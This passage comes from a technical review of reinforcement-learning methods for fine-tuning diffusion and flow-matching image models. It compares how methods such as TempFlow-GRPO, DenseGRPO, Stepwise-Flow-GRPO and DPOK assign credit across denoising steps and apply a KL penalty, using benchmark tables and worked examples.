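| Li and colleagues, FLUX | Untrained | 0.313 | |
| | DanceGRPO | 0.360 | 698 |
| | MixGRPO | 0.359 | 289 |
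| | BranchGRPO | 0.363 | 493 |
| | BranchGRPO with depth pruning | 0.369 | 314 |

The savings in time are more impressive than the gains in score. DanceGRPO had a higher ImageReward than TreeGRPO (1.37 against 1.33). *BranchGRPO* claims in its abstract an improvement of up to 16% over DanceGRPO, but the HPS figures show at most 2.5%. Plain BranchGRPO achieved a 16% gain over the untrained model.

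Depth pruning skips the gradient in a window of four steps, which begins at the last split and shifts towards cleaner states during training. The program still generates and scores all the images. Discarding these gradients improved the score, which makes sense if the later steps contribute mostly noise to the gradient.

Tree sampling depends on images from a shared beginning being varied enough to learn from. Li and colleagues compared 4,096 images from their sampler with as many from DanceGRPO's and found the two distributions very similar. They also proved that each image in a tree has the same distribution as an ordinary sample. But the images within one tree are related, so 16 of them carry less information than 16 independent ones.

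### Noise at one step only

If only one step is random, any difference between images from the same state must come from that step. TempFlow-GRPO uses this idea. It runs the ODE sampler from x_T to a chosen state x_t, uses an SDE step to produce several different next states, and finishes each one with the ODE sampler. It then repeats this for the other steps. *Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2025) describes nearly the same procedure, called G²RPO.

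In G²RPO, each group consists of 12 images that share the state x_t. The group mean estimates the value of x_t, so the group advantage is a step advantage, except that it is divided by the standard deviation. TempFlow-GRPO uses four starting noises with six branches each. Pooling all 24 images would let differences between starting noises affect the advantage, so He, Fu and colleagues compare each image only with the others from the same starting noise.

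These are values for a deterministic finish, whereas DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO train a stochastic sampler. This is arguably an improvement, since people usually deploy the ODE sampler. He, Fu and colleagues go too far when they attribute every improvement that depends on the model's parameters to the branching step. The same network also makes the deterministic steps, so changing its parameters changes those too. Their argument does establish that the randomness comes from the branching step, which is enough to assign credit for the noise.

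Zhou and colleagues noticed that the score of a noisy state also depends on how many steps the sampler takes to finish it. They therefore finish each state in three ways, visiting every remaining step, every second one or every third one, and add up the three advantages. They trained FLUX with a 16-step sampler and limited the updates to the noisier half of the steps. With HPS as the only reward, the HPS scores were:

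| Method | HPS |
|---|---|
| FLUX, untrained | 0.305 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.353 |
| MixGRPO | 0.378 |
| G²RPO with one way of finishing | 0.376 |
| G²RPO with three ways of finishing | 0.385 |

Adding noise at a single step clearly beat DanceGRPO, but it clearly beat MixGRPO, which adds noise over a short window of steps, only when combined with three ways of finishing the denoising. When Zhou and colleagues added the CLIP score as a second reward, G²RPO reached an HPS of 0.372 with one way of finishing and 0.376 with three, compared with 0.363 for MixGRPO. On a broader benchmark, the version with one way of finishing improved on attributes, relations and text but got worse on style and layout. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to overfitting the reward model.

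TempFlow-GRPO learned faster per update than Flow-GRPO. After 3,800 updates of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, its GenEval score was 0.97, against 0.88 for Flow-GRPO. It reached 0.95 after about 2,000 updates, while Flow-GRPO took about 5,600. The TempFlow-GRPO runs also used the step weights described below.

This approach needs a separate set of finished images for each trained step. He, Fu and colleagues estimate that sampling takes 4.5 times as much computation as in Flow-GRPO. With 24 images for each of ten steps, the program also has to score about 240 images per prompt, ten times as many as Flow-GRPO.

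Going by the published procedure, G²RPO needs about six times as many network runs during sampling as DanceGRPO and at least eight times as many reward queries. With three ways of finishing the denoising, the multiples rise to roughly 11 and 24. Savings in the update offset part of this extra computation, because all 12 images in a group share the same x_t and the network has to process that state only once.

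### Weighting and grouping the steps

A less compute-intensive approach gives every step the same credit but weights the steps' losses differently. He, Fu and colleagues multiply each step's loss by the standard deviation of the noise added at that step, scaled so that the weights average 1. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, a step at t = 0.9 gets nine times the weight of a step at t = 0.1.

The argument for multiplying each step's gradient by its noise level σ is that this cancels a 1/σ factor, which would otherwise make low-noise steps dominate the expected gradient. They would dominate because, after the group advantage is divided by its standard deviation, its average product with the noise has the same size at every step, however little that step affects the reward.

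This derivation holds when each step has its own group of images and its own standard deviation, as in TempFlow-GRPO. Ordinary Flow-GRPO uses a single standard deviation for the whole trajectory, so the expected contributions are not distorted in this way. There, the low-noise steps dominate only the noise in the gradient, and the weights help by reducing that noise.

In the two-step example, the weights would be 1.67 and 0.33. With uniform credit, they reduce the variance of the whole gradient from 182 to 64, about four-fifths of the reduction that exact step advantages achieve. The expected gradient stays the same here only because the two steps contribute equally to it. In general, reweighting changes the expected gradient, so it relies on the assumption that boosting some steps at the expense of others does little harm.

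After 1,200 updates, the weights raised Flow-GRPO's GenEval score from 0.82 to 0.92. Branching added about 0.05, and comparing images from the same starting noise added about 0.02. The weights therefore helped the most on this task, and they need no additional images.

In *PCPO*, Lee and Ye (2025) also trace unstable training to the sampler, whose mathematical structure gives some steps far more influence than others. They reformulate the objective and reweight the steps so that each receives proportionate credit, which requires no extra sampling. They report faster convergence and better images than DanceGRPO, and attribute the better images to less model collapse, the deterioration that can occur when a model trains repeatedly on its own outputs.

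*Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) presents Chunk-GRPO, which optimises the policy over groups of steps, called chunks, rather than single steps. The paper notes that the standard advantage is the same at every step. Grouping alone would not fix this. If a chunk's importance ratio is the product of its steps' ratios, its gradient at the start of an update is the sum of their gradients, so each step gets the same credit as before. The clipping does change, because it then applies to the whole chunk. Chunking also assumes that neighbouring steps do similar work and can share one weight.

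### Better credit or more images

Most of these methods change the number of images per prompt as well as the division of credit, and more images reduce noise on their own. Ding and Ye trained TreeGRPO with trees of different shapes:

| Trees per prompt | Children per state | Branching steps | Images per prompt | Seconds per iteration | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 39.4 | 0.327 |
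| 2 | 2 | 3 | 16 | 60.0 | 0.338 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 59.6 | 0.354 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 27 | 70.0 | 0.374 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 54 | 120.2 | 0.377 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 64 | 126.3 | 0.382 |

The score rises with the number of images. With 8 or 16 images, TreeGRPO scored below DanceGRPO's 0.356, although each iteration took about a third of the time or less. Ding and Ye do not state how many images DanceGRPO drew per prompt. The shape of the tree also matters, since the deeper of the two trees with 16 images scored higher. But that tree trains an extra denoising step, so its advantage may not come from dividing credit better.

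Li and colleagues found the same trend with 16, 81 and 256 images per prompt, and present it as a strength of their method. With 81 images, a training step took 680 seconds with their method and more than 3,500 with DanceGRPO. This suggests that trees are valuable mainly because they make large groups practical.

For TempFlow-GRPO, He, Fu and colleagues kept the group size at 24 to match Flow-GRPO, but this equalises the number of images per step, not per prompt. Flow-GRPO with 240 images per prompt would be a fairer comparison. Their results by training time are more informative because they include the time spent on extra sampling. At higher resolutions, TempFlow-GRPO reached Flow-GRPO's final score in 33% to 50% of the time, though the cause of the saving is unclear.

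The noise-based weights and, less clearly, DPOK's value network provide the best evidence that the division of credit itself matters, because neither adds images. A direct test would use the same tree and images twice, once with averaged credit for each branch and once with each image's own advantage applied to every step that led to it. Ding and Ye varied the tree's shape and the position of the branching window but did not run this comparison.

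Small differences between these methods also mean little because baseline scores vary so much between studies. Xue and colleagues reported an HPS of 0.372 for FLUX trained with DanceGRPO on that reward, while Li and colleagues obtained 0.360 and Zhou and colleagues 0.353. MixGRPO scored 0.359 in one of these comparisons and 0.378 in the other. The studies used different settings, such as the number of sampling steps, but scores for a single method differ by about 0.02, more than BranchGRPO's lead over DanceGRPO.

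## Rewards for intermediate steps

Tree and branching methods estimate the value of a noisy state by denoising it to completion several times with different noise. Other methods give each noisy state a single score and credit a denoising step with the change in that score. The model then receives a dense reward, one at every step instead of only at the end. But PickScore, ImageReward and GenEval's object detector are built for clean images, so their output for a half-noised state means little. A method must either turn the noisy state into a clean image first or use a reward model that works on noisy states.

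### Two previews of the finished image

The faster way to get an image to score from an intermediate state x_t is to use the predicted clean image described earlier, also called the Tweedie estimate. In a flow-matching model this is x_t − t · v, which takes almost no extra computation because the sampler has already computed the velocity v. The slower way is to finish the image from x_t with the ODE sampler. With a 10-step sampler, finishing every intermediate state takes 10 + 9 + ... + 1 = 55 network runs per trajectory, although the sampler has already made ten of them. Either way, the reward function has to score 11 images per trajectory instead of one.

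Both previews can be badly wrong at high noise. Suppose the training images are the numbers −1 and 1, equally common, and a straight-line flow has learned them perfectly. The one-jump estimate is then tanh((1 − t) · x_t / t²). Let the reward be −(x_0² − 1)², which is 0 for both real images and −1 for the number 0. At t = 0.5, the state 0.1 has an estimate of 0.20, which scores −0.92, while the state 0.5 has an estimate of 0.76, which scores −0.18. Both states will end as real images with a reward of 0, but the first scores much lower because both images are still likely and the estimate averages them. An aesthetic predictor can likewise give a low score to a blurry preview of an image that will turn out well.

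ODE completion avoids this error, because it takes every positive state to 1 and every negative state to −1. It makes a different one when the remaining steps are random. Let the reward now be x_0 itself. From the state 0.1, a sampler that exactly reverses the noising process ends at 1 about 60% of the time and at −1 otherwise, so the state is worth 0.20. ODE completion gives it a score of 1, and gives the neighbouring state −0.1 a score of −1. (Flow-GRPO's sampler uses half the noise strength of the exact reversal, so its true value lies between 0.20 and 1.)

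Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*, incorrectly justify ODE completion as an average over the images that the SDE sampler could produce from the same state. The two samplers share the same overall distribution at each noise level, but this does not make the ODE's result from a given state the average of the SDE's outcomes from that state. In the example, the average is 0.20 and the ODE's result is 1.

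*DenseGRPO* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using one ODE step, two steps or all the remaining steps to produce each preview. Twenty training updates took 11, 13 and 19 GPU hours. Using all the remaining steps still gave the best results for the same training time, while one-step previews did worse than Flow-GRPO, which uses no previews.

Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, describe their previews as Tweedie estimates, but by default they use five ODE steps from every state. This adds 50 steps per trajectory, nearly as many as full completion would. They warn in the main text that one to three steps give noisy rewards and weaken training. In the supplement, however, they compare two, five and eight steps and find similar results. The evidence against a single jump is therefore fairly consistent,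 but it is unclear how many steps are enough.

### When a gain is the right credit

Let S(x_t) be the score of the preview made from x_t, with S(x_0) = r(x_0). The gain of a denoising step is

g_t = S(x_(t−1)) − S(x_t)

As with step advantages, the intermediate scores cancel, so the gains add up to r(x_0) − S(x_T). Savani and colleagues infer that maximising the gains is equivalent to maximising the improvement from the initial noise to the final image, which is true of the sum. But the intermediate scores would cancel even if they were random numbers, so the cancellation is not evidence that each step received the right share of the total.

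Their update credits each step only with its own gain. S(x_t) acts as a baseline and drops out on average. Apart from normalisation and clipping, the expected contribution of the step is

E[ S(x_(t−1)) · ∇ log p_θ(x_(t−1) | x_t) ]

The exact gradient uses the value V(x_(t−1)) instead of S(x_(t−1)). Crediting a step with its own gain is therefore sound if S and V differ only by a term that depends on x_t alone. Otherwise, it favours steps that improve the preview whether or not they improve the final image.

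In the two-step example, finishing without noise from 0.2 gives 0.1, which scores −0.81, and finishing from 0.4 scores −0.36. The gains are 0.45 and 0.0575, compared with true step advantages of 0.70 and 0.0675. The previews score too high because they leave out the noise still to come. This error is the same for every trajectory, so it doesn't change the expected gradient. The error in the one-jump estimate from the −1 and 1 example is more harmful, because the resulting gains push the model to commit early to one of the two numbers even though every finished image is already perfect.

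Savani and colleagues avoid using the preview scores directly as rewards because, they argue, this would optimise the previews instead of the final image. Subtracting S(x_t) reduces noise but doesn't solve that problem, since it only changes the baseline. Deng and colleagues found that the version without the subtraction already learned better than Flow-GRPO.

An update could instead credit a step with its own gain plus the gains from all later steps. These add up to r(x_0) − S(x_t). Like DPOK's weight, this sum is correct on average even if the previews are poor, but it includes the noise from later steps.

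### Scores that rise and fall

Savani and colleagues support step credit by plotting the PickScore of the previews along two trajectories for the same prompt. One curve dips at t = 0.86 and recovers, the other drops sharply at t = 0.71, and both end at about 0.90. They conclude that uniform credit would reinforce poor steps that later steps had corrected. Tong and colleagues find similar oscillations with full ODE completions.

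An exact value function would also produce such curves. The expected change in V from any state is zero, so V rises after a lucky draw and falls after an unlucky one. The curves would also look much the same if the previews were inaccurate, and a dip might then come from an error in the preview rather than a harmful step.

A better test would be to draw many next states from the same x_t and average their gains. If S equals V, the average is zero. Savani and colleagues measured the average size of the gains on 256 prompts and found it was largest at the early steps. Because they ignored the sign, their measurement cannot show whether the previews are biased.

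The curves also weaken one of the paper's theoretical arguments. Savani and colleagues cite a result that choosing the largest immediate gain is nearly optimal when the reward is monotone and submodular, which roughly means that it never falls as steps are added and the gains diminish. They acknowledge that they have not verified submodularity, and their plot shows falling scores, which conflicts with monotonicity.

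### Training on gains

Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, the method of Savani and colleagues, replaces Flow-GRPO's single advantage with one for each step. All the trajectories in a group start from the same noise. The method subtracts from each gain the mean over every image and step in the group, then divides by the standard deviation. DenseGRPO normalises the gains separately at each step, which gives late steps as much weight as early ones even when their gains are tiny. Savani and colleagues found that normalising over all steps together made learning faster than normalising each step separately, with a similar final reward.

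They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 10 sampling steps and compared the method with Flow-GRPO in four settings, using PickScore, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, a large vision-language model that scores images. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO learned faster per update in all four and reached a higher final reward in three. For models trained on PickScore, the GenEval scores were:

| | Without guidance | With guidance |
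|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Stepwise-Flow-GRPO | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The previews slow down each iteration. According to the supplement, with PickScore generation took 24.4 seconds instead of 13.7, and with ImageReward it took 29.8 instead of 7.9. But the method needed only a third to half as many iterations to reach a given reward, and Savani and colleagues report that it converged 20% to 40% faster in total time.

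The supplement also reports a GenEval score of 0.87 after 400 GPU hours of training on GenEval itself, compared with 0.72 for Flow-GRPO. This comparison is weak evidence of how good each method can get, because Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 in its own paper.

### Adjusting the sampler's noise

Both teams also changed the sampler. To avoid the leftover noise described earlier, Savani and colleagues replaced Flow-GRPO's SDE with a sampler that follows the same rule as Flow-CPS. The size of its fresh noise is

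q = η · (t − h) · √(1 − t)

and the experiments use η = 0.9. Savani and colleagues state that this schedule adds the most noise at t = 1, but the formula gives zero there. With steps of 0.1, the noise peaks at t = 0.7. The first step is therefore deterministic, and every trajectory in the group passes through the same second state. The policy gradient has nothing to learn from at that step, even though the argument for step credit stresses the early ones. The new sampler nevertheless improved both methods, and Stepwise-Flow-GRPO kept its lead.

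Deng and colleagues used gains to set the noise level for each timestep. With Flow-GRPO's usual setting of a = 0.7, all the trajectories they plotted had negative gains at the second-to-last step. Lowering a to 0.5 balanced the gains better, while raising it to 0.8 made the early gains more varied but the late ones more lopsided. Before training, they count the positive and negative gains at each timestep, then raise the noise slightly if the counts are nearly equal and lower it otherwise.

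Deng and colleagues argue that a step with only negative gains gives the model no positive guidance. But DenseGRPO subtracts the group's mean gain at each step, so some images still get positive advantages. Leftover noise is a more likely problem, since finishing an overly noisy state with the ODE gives a worse picture. Leftover noise would also explain the negative gains, which indicate that the ODE previews overestimate what the SDE sampler achieves. In the ablation, the calibrated noise beat a uniform a = 0.7, and DenseGRPO beat Flow-GRPO even with the uniform setting.

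### Credit for later gains

Savani and colleagues tried giving each step some credit for later gains, since rewarding only immediate gains could be short-sighted. They multiplied the credit by 0.95 for each step of delay, so even the first of ten steps would receive 63% of the last gain. (Their printed formula adds up the gains of earlier steps, presumably because of a change in numbering.) The added credit brought no significant improvement in their test, which covered only PickScore on GenEval prompts. Either the five-step previews were close enough to the true values, or the extra noise cancelled out the benefit.

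TurningPoint-GRPO, the method of Tong and colleagues, gives long-run credit only to selected steps. The overall trend of a trajectory is the sign of r(x_0) − S(x_T). A step is a turning point if it meets three conditions:

- The previous step moved the score against the overall trend.
- This step moves the score with the trend.
- The final reward lies on the same side of S(x_t) as the step's own move.

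A step that reverses a move against the trajectory's overall trend receives r(x_0) − S(x_t), the final reward minus the score before the step, instead of its own gain. Suppose the scores along a three-step trajectory are 5.0, 4.6, 4.8 and 5.6. The overall trend is upward, but the first step lowers the score. The second step reverses that decline, so its credit rises from 0.2 to 5.6 − 4.6 = 1.0. The first and third steps keep their own gains of −0.4 and 0.8.

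A stricter version selects a turning point only if the final reward also lies beyond S(x_(t−1)), which guarantees that the long-run credit is larger than the step's own gain. The first denoising step has no step before it, so it counts as a turning point if it moves with the overall trend. Turning points are fairly rare, with about four to six in a batch of 36 samples.

The rule does not correct the most serious error of short-sighted credit, which is to penalise a step that makes the preview worse but prepares a later improvement. Tong and colleagues prove that the long-run credit always has the same sign as the step's own gain, so the first step in the example would still be penalised if it had this effect. Selection also depends on the random draws after the step, so a good step followed by bad draws may not qualify. If the previews were exact values, later gains would average zero and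 the extra credit would mostly add noise.

Deng and colleagues and Tong and colleagues both trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO's basic setup. The scores on the three training rewards were:

| Reward | Flow-GRPO, original figures | DenseGRPO | Flow-GRPO, rerun by Tong and colleagues | TurningPoint-GRPO, stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.967 | 0.973 |
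| Text rendering | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.958 | 0.965 |
| PickScore | 23.31 | 24.64 | 24.02 | 24.67 |

The rerun of Flow-GRPO did much better than the original on PickScore and about as well as DenseGRPO on the other two tasks, probably in part because Tong and colleagues used a KL penalty 100 times weaker. They also used newer versions of some reward models. The two halves of the table are therefore not directly comparable, but baseline settings evidently matter about as much as the choice of method.

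The improvements on PickScore are the most convincing. DenseGRPO's model also scored higher than Flow-GRPO's on the aesthetic predictor, at 6.35 against 5.92, although its score on DeQA, a measure of image quality, fell from 4.22 to 4.06. In a separate PickScore run, Tong and colleagues removed the KL penalty, and their method needed about 700 updates to match Flow-GRPO's result after 2,300. It also did better for the same training time. They compared it with Flow-GRPO and with TempFlow-GRPO's branching, which reached 24.45 on PickScore. They report no run with plain gains, so the benefit of turning points themselves is unknown.

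### Dense rewards in 2024

By 2024, several quite different methods used dense rewards. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced TDPO-R, which trains a "temporal critic" to predict the final reward from a noisy state x_t. To save memory, the critic reuses the reward model's image encoder and adds a small five-layer network. The "temporal reward" for a step is the final reward minus the critic's prediction from x_t.

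This is the same weight that DPOK gives a step, so the critic supplies a baseline rather than a separate reward for each state. The paper's gradient formula correctly uses the state before the step, but its formal definition attaches the temporal reward to the state after the step. Taken literally, that definition would be useless, because with a perfect critic r(x_0) − V(x_(t−1)) reflects only the randomness of later steps. TDPO-R also updates the model after each timestep instead of once per batch, and periodically resets the critic's most active neurons to reduce over-optimisation.

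In *A Dense Reward View on Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion with Preference*, Yang, Chen and Zhou (2024) started from DPO, which treats the whole denoising chain as a single decision. They instead assumed an unobserved reward at every step, without scoring intermediate states, and discounted it over time so that the first steps count most in the loss. Their results were competitive with strong baselines. As with TempFlow-GRPO's noise weights, the emphasis on early steps comes from an assumption about how images form, not from measuring what a particular step did.

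Step-aware preference optimisation (SPO) did compare intermediate states. Its paper, now titled *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (2024), describes a sampler that draws several candidates for x_(t−1) from the same x_t. A preference model that accepts noisy states picks the best candidate, x^w, and the worst, x^l. In the form given by *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025), the loss for the pair is

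−log logistic( β · log[p_θ(x^w | x_t) / p_ref(x^w | x_t)] − β · log[p_θ(x^l | x_t) / p_ref(x^l | x_t)] )

where p_ref is the reference model and β sets the scale. Minimising it makes the better candidate more probable relative to the worse one. The sampler then continues from a randomly chosen candidate, so the next pair also shares a starting state. At the noisiest steps, SPO uses ordinary sampling and makes no comparisons.

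Because both candidates come from the same state, luck in earlier steps cannot affect the comparison. But they also look very similar, which directs the training towards fine details. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) criticises SPO for favouring texture, lighting and colour over layout, and for improving the match to the prompt only slightly. That paper proposes a rival method, but SPO's new title also emphasises aesthetics. The SPO paper also describes a variant that takes several denoising steps from each candidate before comparing them, which should make the differences easier to see.

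### Reward models that read noisy states

SPO trained its preference model on images with artificially added noise. In *DRM* (CVPR 2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained a reward model in a similar way but built it from a diffusion model. A network trained to denoise images can already interpret noisy arrays, and it takes the timestep as an input. They removed the last three layers of the Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium transformer and added a small network that outputs a score. They then trained the model on 1.4 million preference examples, adding noise at a random level to both images in each pair and training it to score the preferred image higher.

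Such a model needs neither a preview nor a decoder. It also avoids penalising a state for a blurry preview when the final image is still undecided, because it can learn how good the images underlying similar noisy arrays tend to be. But it learns this from its training images, whereas V averages over the images that the current diffusion model would make. Its scores may diverge from V as fine-tuning changes the diffusion model.

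On a test set of human preferences, the reward model picked the preferred image 74.0% of the time without noise, 73.0% at timestep 500 and 65.1% at timestep 750, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the decline is unavoidable, because noise hides details that influenced the annotators. The paper gives no figures for higher noise, where the layout takes shape. At a lower resolution, starting from pretrained rather than random weights raised accuracy on clean images from 59.3% to 71.9% after one pass through the data.

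The training method, Step-GRPO, draws six candidates from a shared state at each step, scores them with DRM and computes GRPO advantages within that group. Each candidate's advantage depends only on its immediate score, so the method is sound to the extent that DRM ranks the candidates in the same order as V. The accuracy figures do not test this directly, because they are for pairs of separate images, whereas the candidates differ only in the noise from one step.

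Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with different reward models:

| Reward model and algorithm | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.01 | 16.76 | 8.95 |
| PickScore with GRPO | 1.14 | 16.94 | 9.64 |
| HPSv3 with GRPO | 1.15 | 16.90 | 9.71 |
| DRM with GRPO | 1.14 | 16.95 | 10.07 |
| DRM with Step-GRPO | 1.17 | 17.04 | 10.28 |

The last two rows use the same reward model, so they give the fairest comparison between terminal and dense rewards. Step-GRPO was slightly better on all three measures and converged about 3.5 times faster in GPU hours. Part of the speedup may come from its smaller groups. Training on DRM raised scores on HPSv3, the third version of HPS, more than training on HPSv3 itself did, which suggests the other runs had not reached their limits.

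A separate experiment provides better evidence that the intermediate scores predict final quality. Without fine-tuning, the sampler drew six candidates at every step and continued from the one that DRM scored highest. This raised ImageReward from 1.01 to 1.15 and HPSv3 from 8.95 to 9.49, although each image took 9.8 seconds instead of 2.9. If the intermediate scores were unrelated to final quality, choosing candidates by those scores would not improve the finished images.

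### Feedback for each part of an image

A reward can also be dense over space, with separate scores for different parts of the finished image. Kordzanganeh, Keshvary and Arian (2024), in *Pixel-wise RL on Diffusion Models*, extended DDPO in this way. Their method, PXPO, takes a map of rewards r^(ij), one for each pixel, and uses the gradient

E[ Σ_ij r^(ij) · Σ_t ∇ log p_θ(x_(t−1)^(ij) | x_t, c) ]

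The log-density of a step is a sum over coordinates, and PXPO multiplies each term by the reward at its position. Stable Diffusion works on compressed arrays, so the program first shrinks the reward map to the same size. Every denoising step receives the same map, so the reward varies across positions but not across steps.

DDPO with the summed reward would multiply every coordinate's term by the rewards of all the pixels. PXPO drops these cross-terms, which Kordzanganeh and colleagues call cross-talk. They justify this by the independence of the pixels, which holds only within one step, given x_t. At the next step, the network combines information from the whole array, so noise in one corner can change an object elsewhere. PXPO leaves out those effects, much as a short-sighted gain leaves out effects on later steps. This makes the gradient estimate less noisy but adds some bias, which is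 probably smallest late in sampling, when the layout no longer changes.

The experiments were small and used Stable Diffusion v1.4. Penalising blue in 64 images of a red taxi raised the average reward from −0.39 to −0.35. In another test, a segmentation model marked hair in 10 portraits, and the average penalty fell from 0.06 to 0.02 over 16 rounds. The segmentation model had labelled part of one man's hat as hair, and the diffusion model learned to redraw the hat so that this no longer happened. In the third, one of the researchers repeatedly marked the trees and the lake in a single landscape. After 15 rounds, the image had more trees and less lake in one run and the reverse in the other, as requested. Kordzanganeh and colleagues did not run DDPO on these tasks, so the experiments show that a model can learn from pixel-level feedback but not that it learns faster this way than from a single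 score.

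## The per-step KL penalty toward the pretrained model

Dense rewards and better credit assignment can raise a model's reward faster, but they do not keep its images close to those of the pretrained model. Fan and colleagues added a KL penalty for this purpose in their method, DPOK, because they expected that a model trained only on a learned reward could overfit to it and lose skills from pretraining. Developers of language models already used a KL penalty to reduce the same risk.

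Fan and colleagues penalise an upper bound on KL(p_θ(x_0 | c) ‖ p_ref(x_0 | c)), the divergence between the finished images of the fine-tuned model and those of the frozen pretrained model p_ref. They use a bound because the divergence itself requires p_θ(x_0 | c), which is an intractable integral over all trajectories. It makes sense to compare only the finished images because the user never sees the intermediate states of the denoising chain, and two models that make the same images by different routes are equally good. In a language model, the trajectory is the answer itself, so the per-token divergences add up to exactly the divergence between whole answers.

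### The bound and its proof

The bound is the sum of the divergences at the single denoising steps:

KL(p_θ(x_0 | c) ‖ p_ref(x_0 | c)) ≤ Σ_t E[ KL(p_θ(x_(t−1) | x_t, c) ‖ p_ref(x_(t−1) | x_t, c)) ]

The average is over the states x_t that the fine-tuned model visits. The proof has two steps, and the prompt stays fixed in both.

1. The first step is the data-processing inequality: throwing away part of the data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. A trajectory consists of a finished image and the path that led to it, so the divergence between trajectories splits into two parts:

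   KL(trajectories) = KL(finished images) + E[ KL(paths that end in the same image) ]

   The second part is never negative, so the divergence between finished images is at most the divergence between trajectories.

2. The second step uses the Markov property. The density of a trajectory is p(x_T) times the product of the densities of its steps. Both models draw x_T from the same Gaussian, so p(x_T) cancels and leaves

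   KL(trajectories) = E[ Σ_t log( p_θ(x_(t−1) | x_t) / p_ref(x_(t−1) | x_t) ) ]

For a given x_t, the average of each logarithm is by definition the KL divergence of that step, which gives the sum in the bound.

With the earlier formula for two Gaussians of equal variance, the objective becomes

J(θ) = E[ r(x_0, c) ] − β · Σ_t E[ ‖μ_θ(x_t, c, t) − μ_ref(x_t, c, t)‖² / (2σ_t²) ]

Fan and colleagues weight the reward and the penalty separately, but only the ratio of the two weights affects the optimum, so β here is the penalty's weight divided by the reward's.

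### How loose the bound can be

In the two-step example, let the pretrained model have θ = 0 and the fine-tuned one θ = 0.1.

| | Shift of the mean | Variance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Second step | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Sum of the steps | | | 0.52 |
| Finished number | 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.039 |

The bound is 13 times the actual divergence between finished numbers. The difference of 0.48 measures how differently the two models arrive at the same finished number, which nobody could detect from the output. The bound can be arbitrarily loose. If the standard deviation of the second step were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the bound would be about 5,000, but the divergence between finished numbers would still be about 0.04.

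A constant factor would do little harm, because a developer could choose a β 13 times smaller. But a smaller β doesn't change each step's share of the penalty. Here the low-noise second step accounts for 96% of it, although both steps move the result equally far. If the two steps could shift their means separately, shifting the first by 0.192 and the second by 0.008 would minimize the penalty for moving the average result by 0.2, reducing it from 0.52 to 0.077. So the penalty limits the total change and also pushes it towards the noisy steps, where the layout of a picture forms. That suits a reward for counting objects better than one for fine texture.

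Real samplers have the same imbalance. In the 1,000-step sampler of Ho and colleagues, the KL penalty for a given change in the predicted noise is about 27 times as large at the last noisy step as at the first. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, the penalty for a given change in velocity is 81 times as large at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9.

A penalty on finished images would not depend on the sampler's noise in this way. Sheng and colleagues analysed the objective with this penalty in one-dimensional cases that can be solved exactly. When the data come from N(0, 1), the reward is −(x − 1)² and the model can only shift its output, the best average output is 1/(1 + β/2), however much noise the sampler adds.

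### The gradient term that DPOK drops

Changing θ affects the penalty in two ways. It moves the predicted mean at a given state x_t, and it also changes which states the sampler reaches. The exact gradient of the sum of divergences therefore has two parts. Writing KL_t for the divergence of the step from x_t,

∇ Σ_t E[KL_t] = Σ_t E[ ∇KL_t ] + Σ_t E[ KL_t · Σ_(s>t) ∇ log p_θ(x_(s−1) | x_s, c) ]

where s > t marks the steps that come before t in sampling. The second part makes earlier steps answer for later divergence. If a step leads to a state where the two models disagree strongly, its own action becomes less probable. Fan and colleagues leave this part out because the sums over later steps take extra computation, and they found that the first part alone worked well. They describe the penalty as an implicit reward, but the part they drop is the one that would treat it as a reward.

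In the two-step example, the dropped part is zero because the models differ by the same amount in every state. It becomes nonzero if fine-tuning has also changed the mean of the second step from x_1 to 1.2 · x_1 and θ shifts only the first mean. The first step's divergence is then 2θ², and the second step's is 2 · x_1², which averages 1 + 2θ². The exact gradient of the penalty with respect to θ is 8θ, half of it from each step. DPOK would use 4θ, because it doesn't account for a larger θ taking the second step to states where the models differ more.

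### DPOK's experiments

Fan and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion v1.5 and trained only low-rank adapters. They used ImageReward as the reward after checking it against human judgements. ImageReward gave a higher score to the image that people preferred in 86% of pairs for prompts about colour, but in only 65% for complex prompts from real users.

Their main experiments trained a separate model for each of four prompts:

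- "A green colored rabbit"
- "A cat and a dog"
- "Four wolves in the park"
- "A dog on the moon"

Each run generated 20,000 images, ten at a time, with five updates after every ten. The rival was supervised fine-tuning on 20,000 images from the pretrained model, with a denoising loss weighted by reward. It had a penalty too, on the squared distance between the two models' predictions. (The published derivation of that penalty relies on the triangle inequality, which does not hold for squared distances. The step is correct if the pretrained model predicts the conditional average exactly.)

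DPOK reached a higher ImageReward than supervised fine-tuning on all four prompts. Supervised fine-tuning also tended to produce over-saturated colours and sometimes scored below the pretrained model on the aesthetic predictor. Eight people compared sets of four images from the two models, made with the same random seeds, and on average preferred DPOK's for both image quality and match to the prompt. The comparison does not separate the effect of DPOK's policy gradient from the effect of learning from its own latest images, since the supervised model saw only a fixed set.

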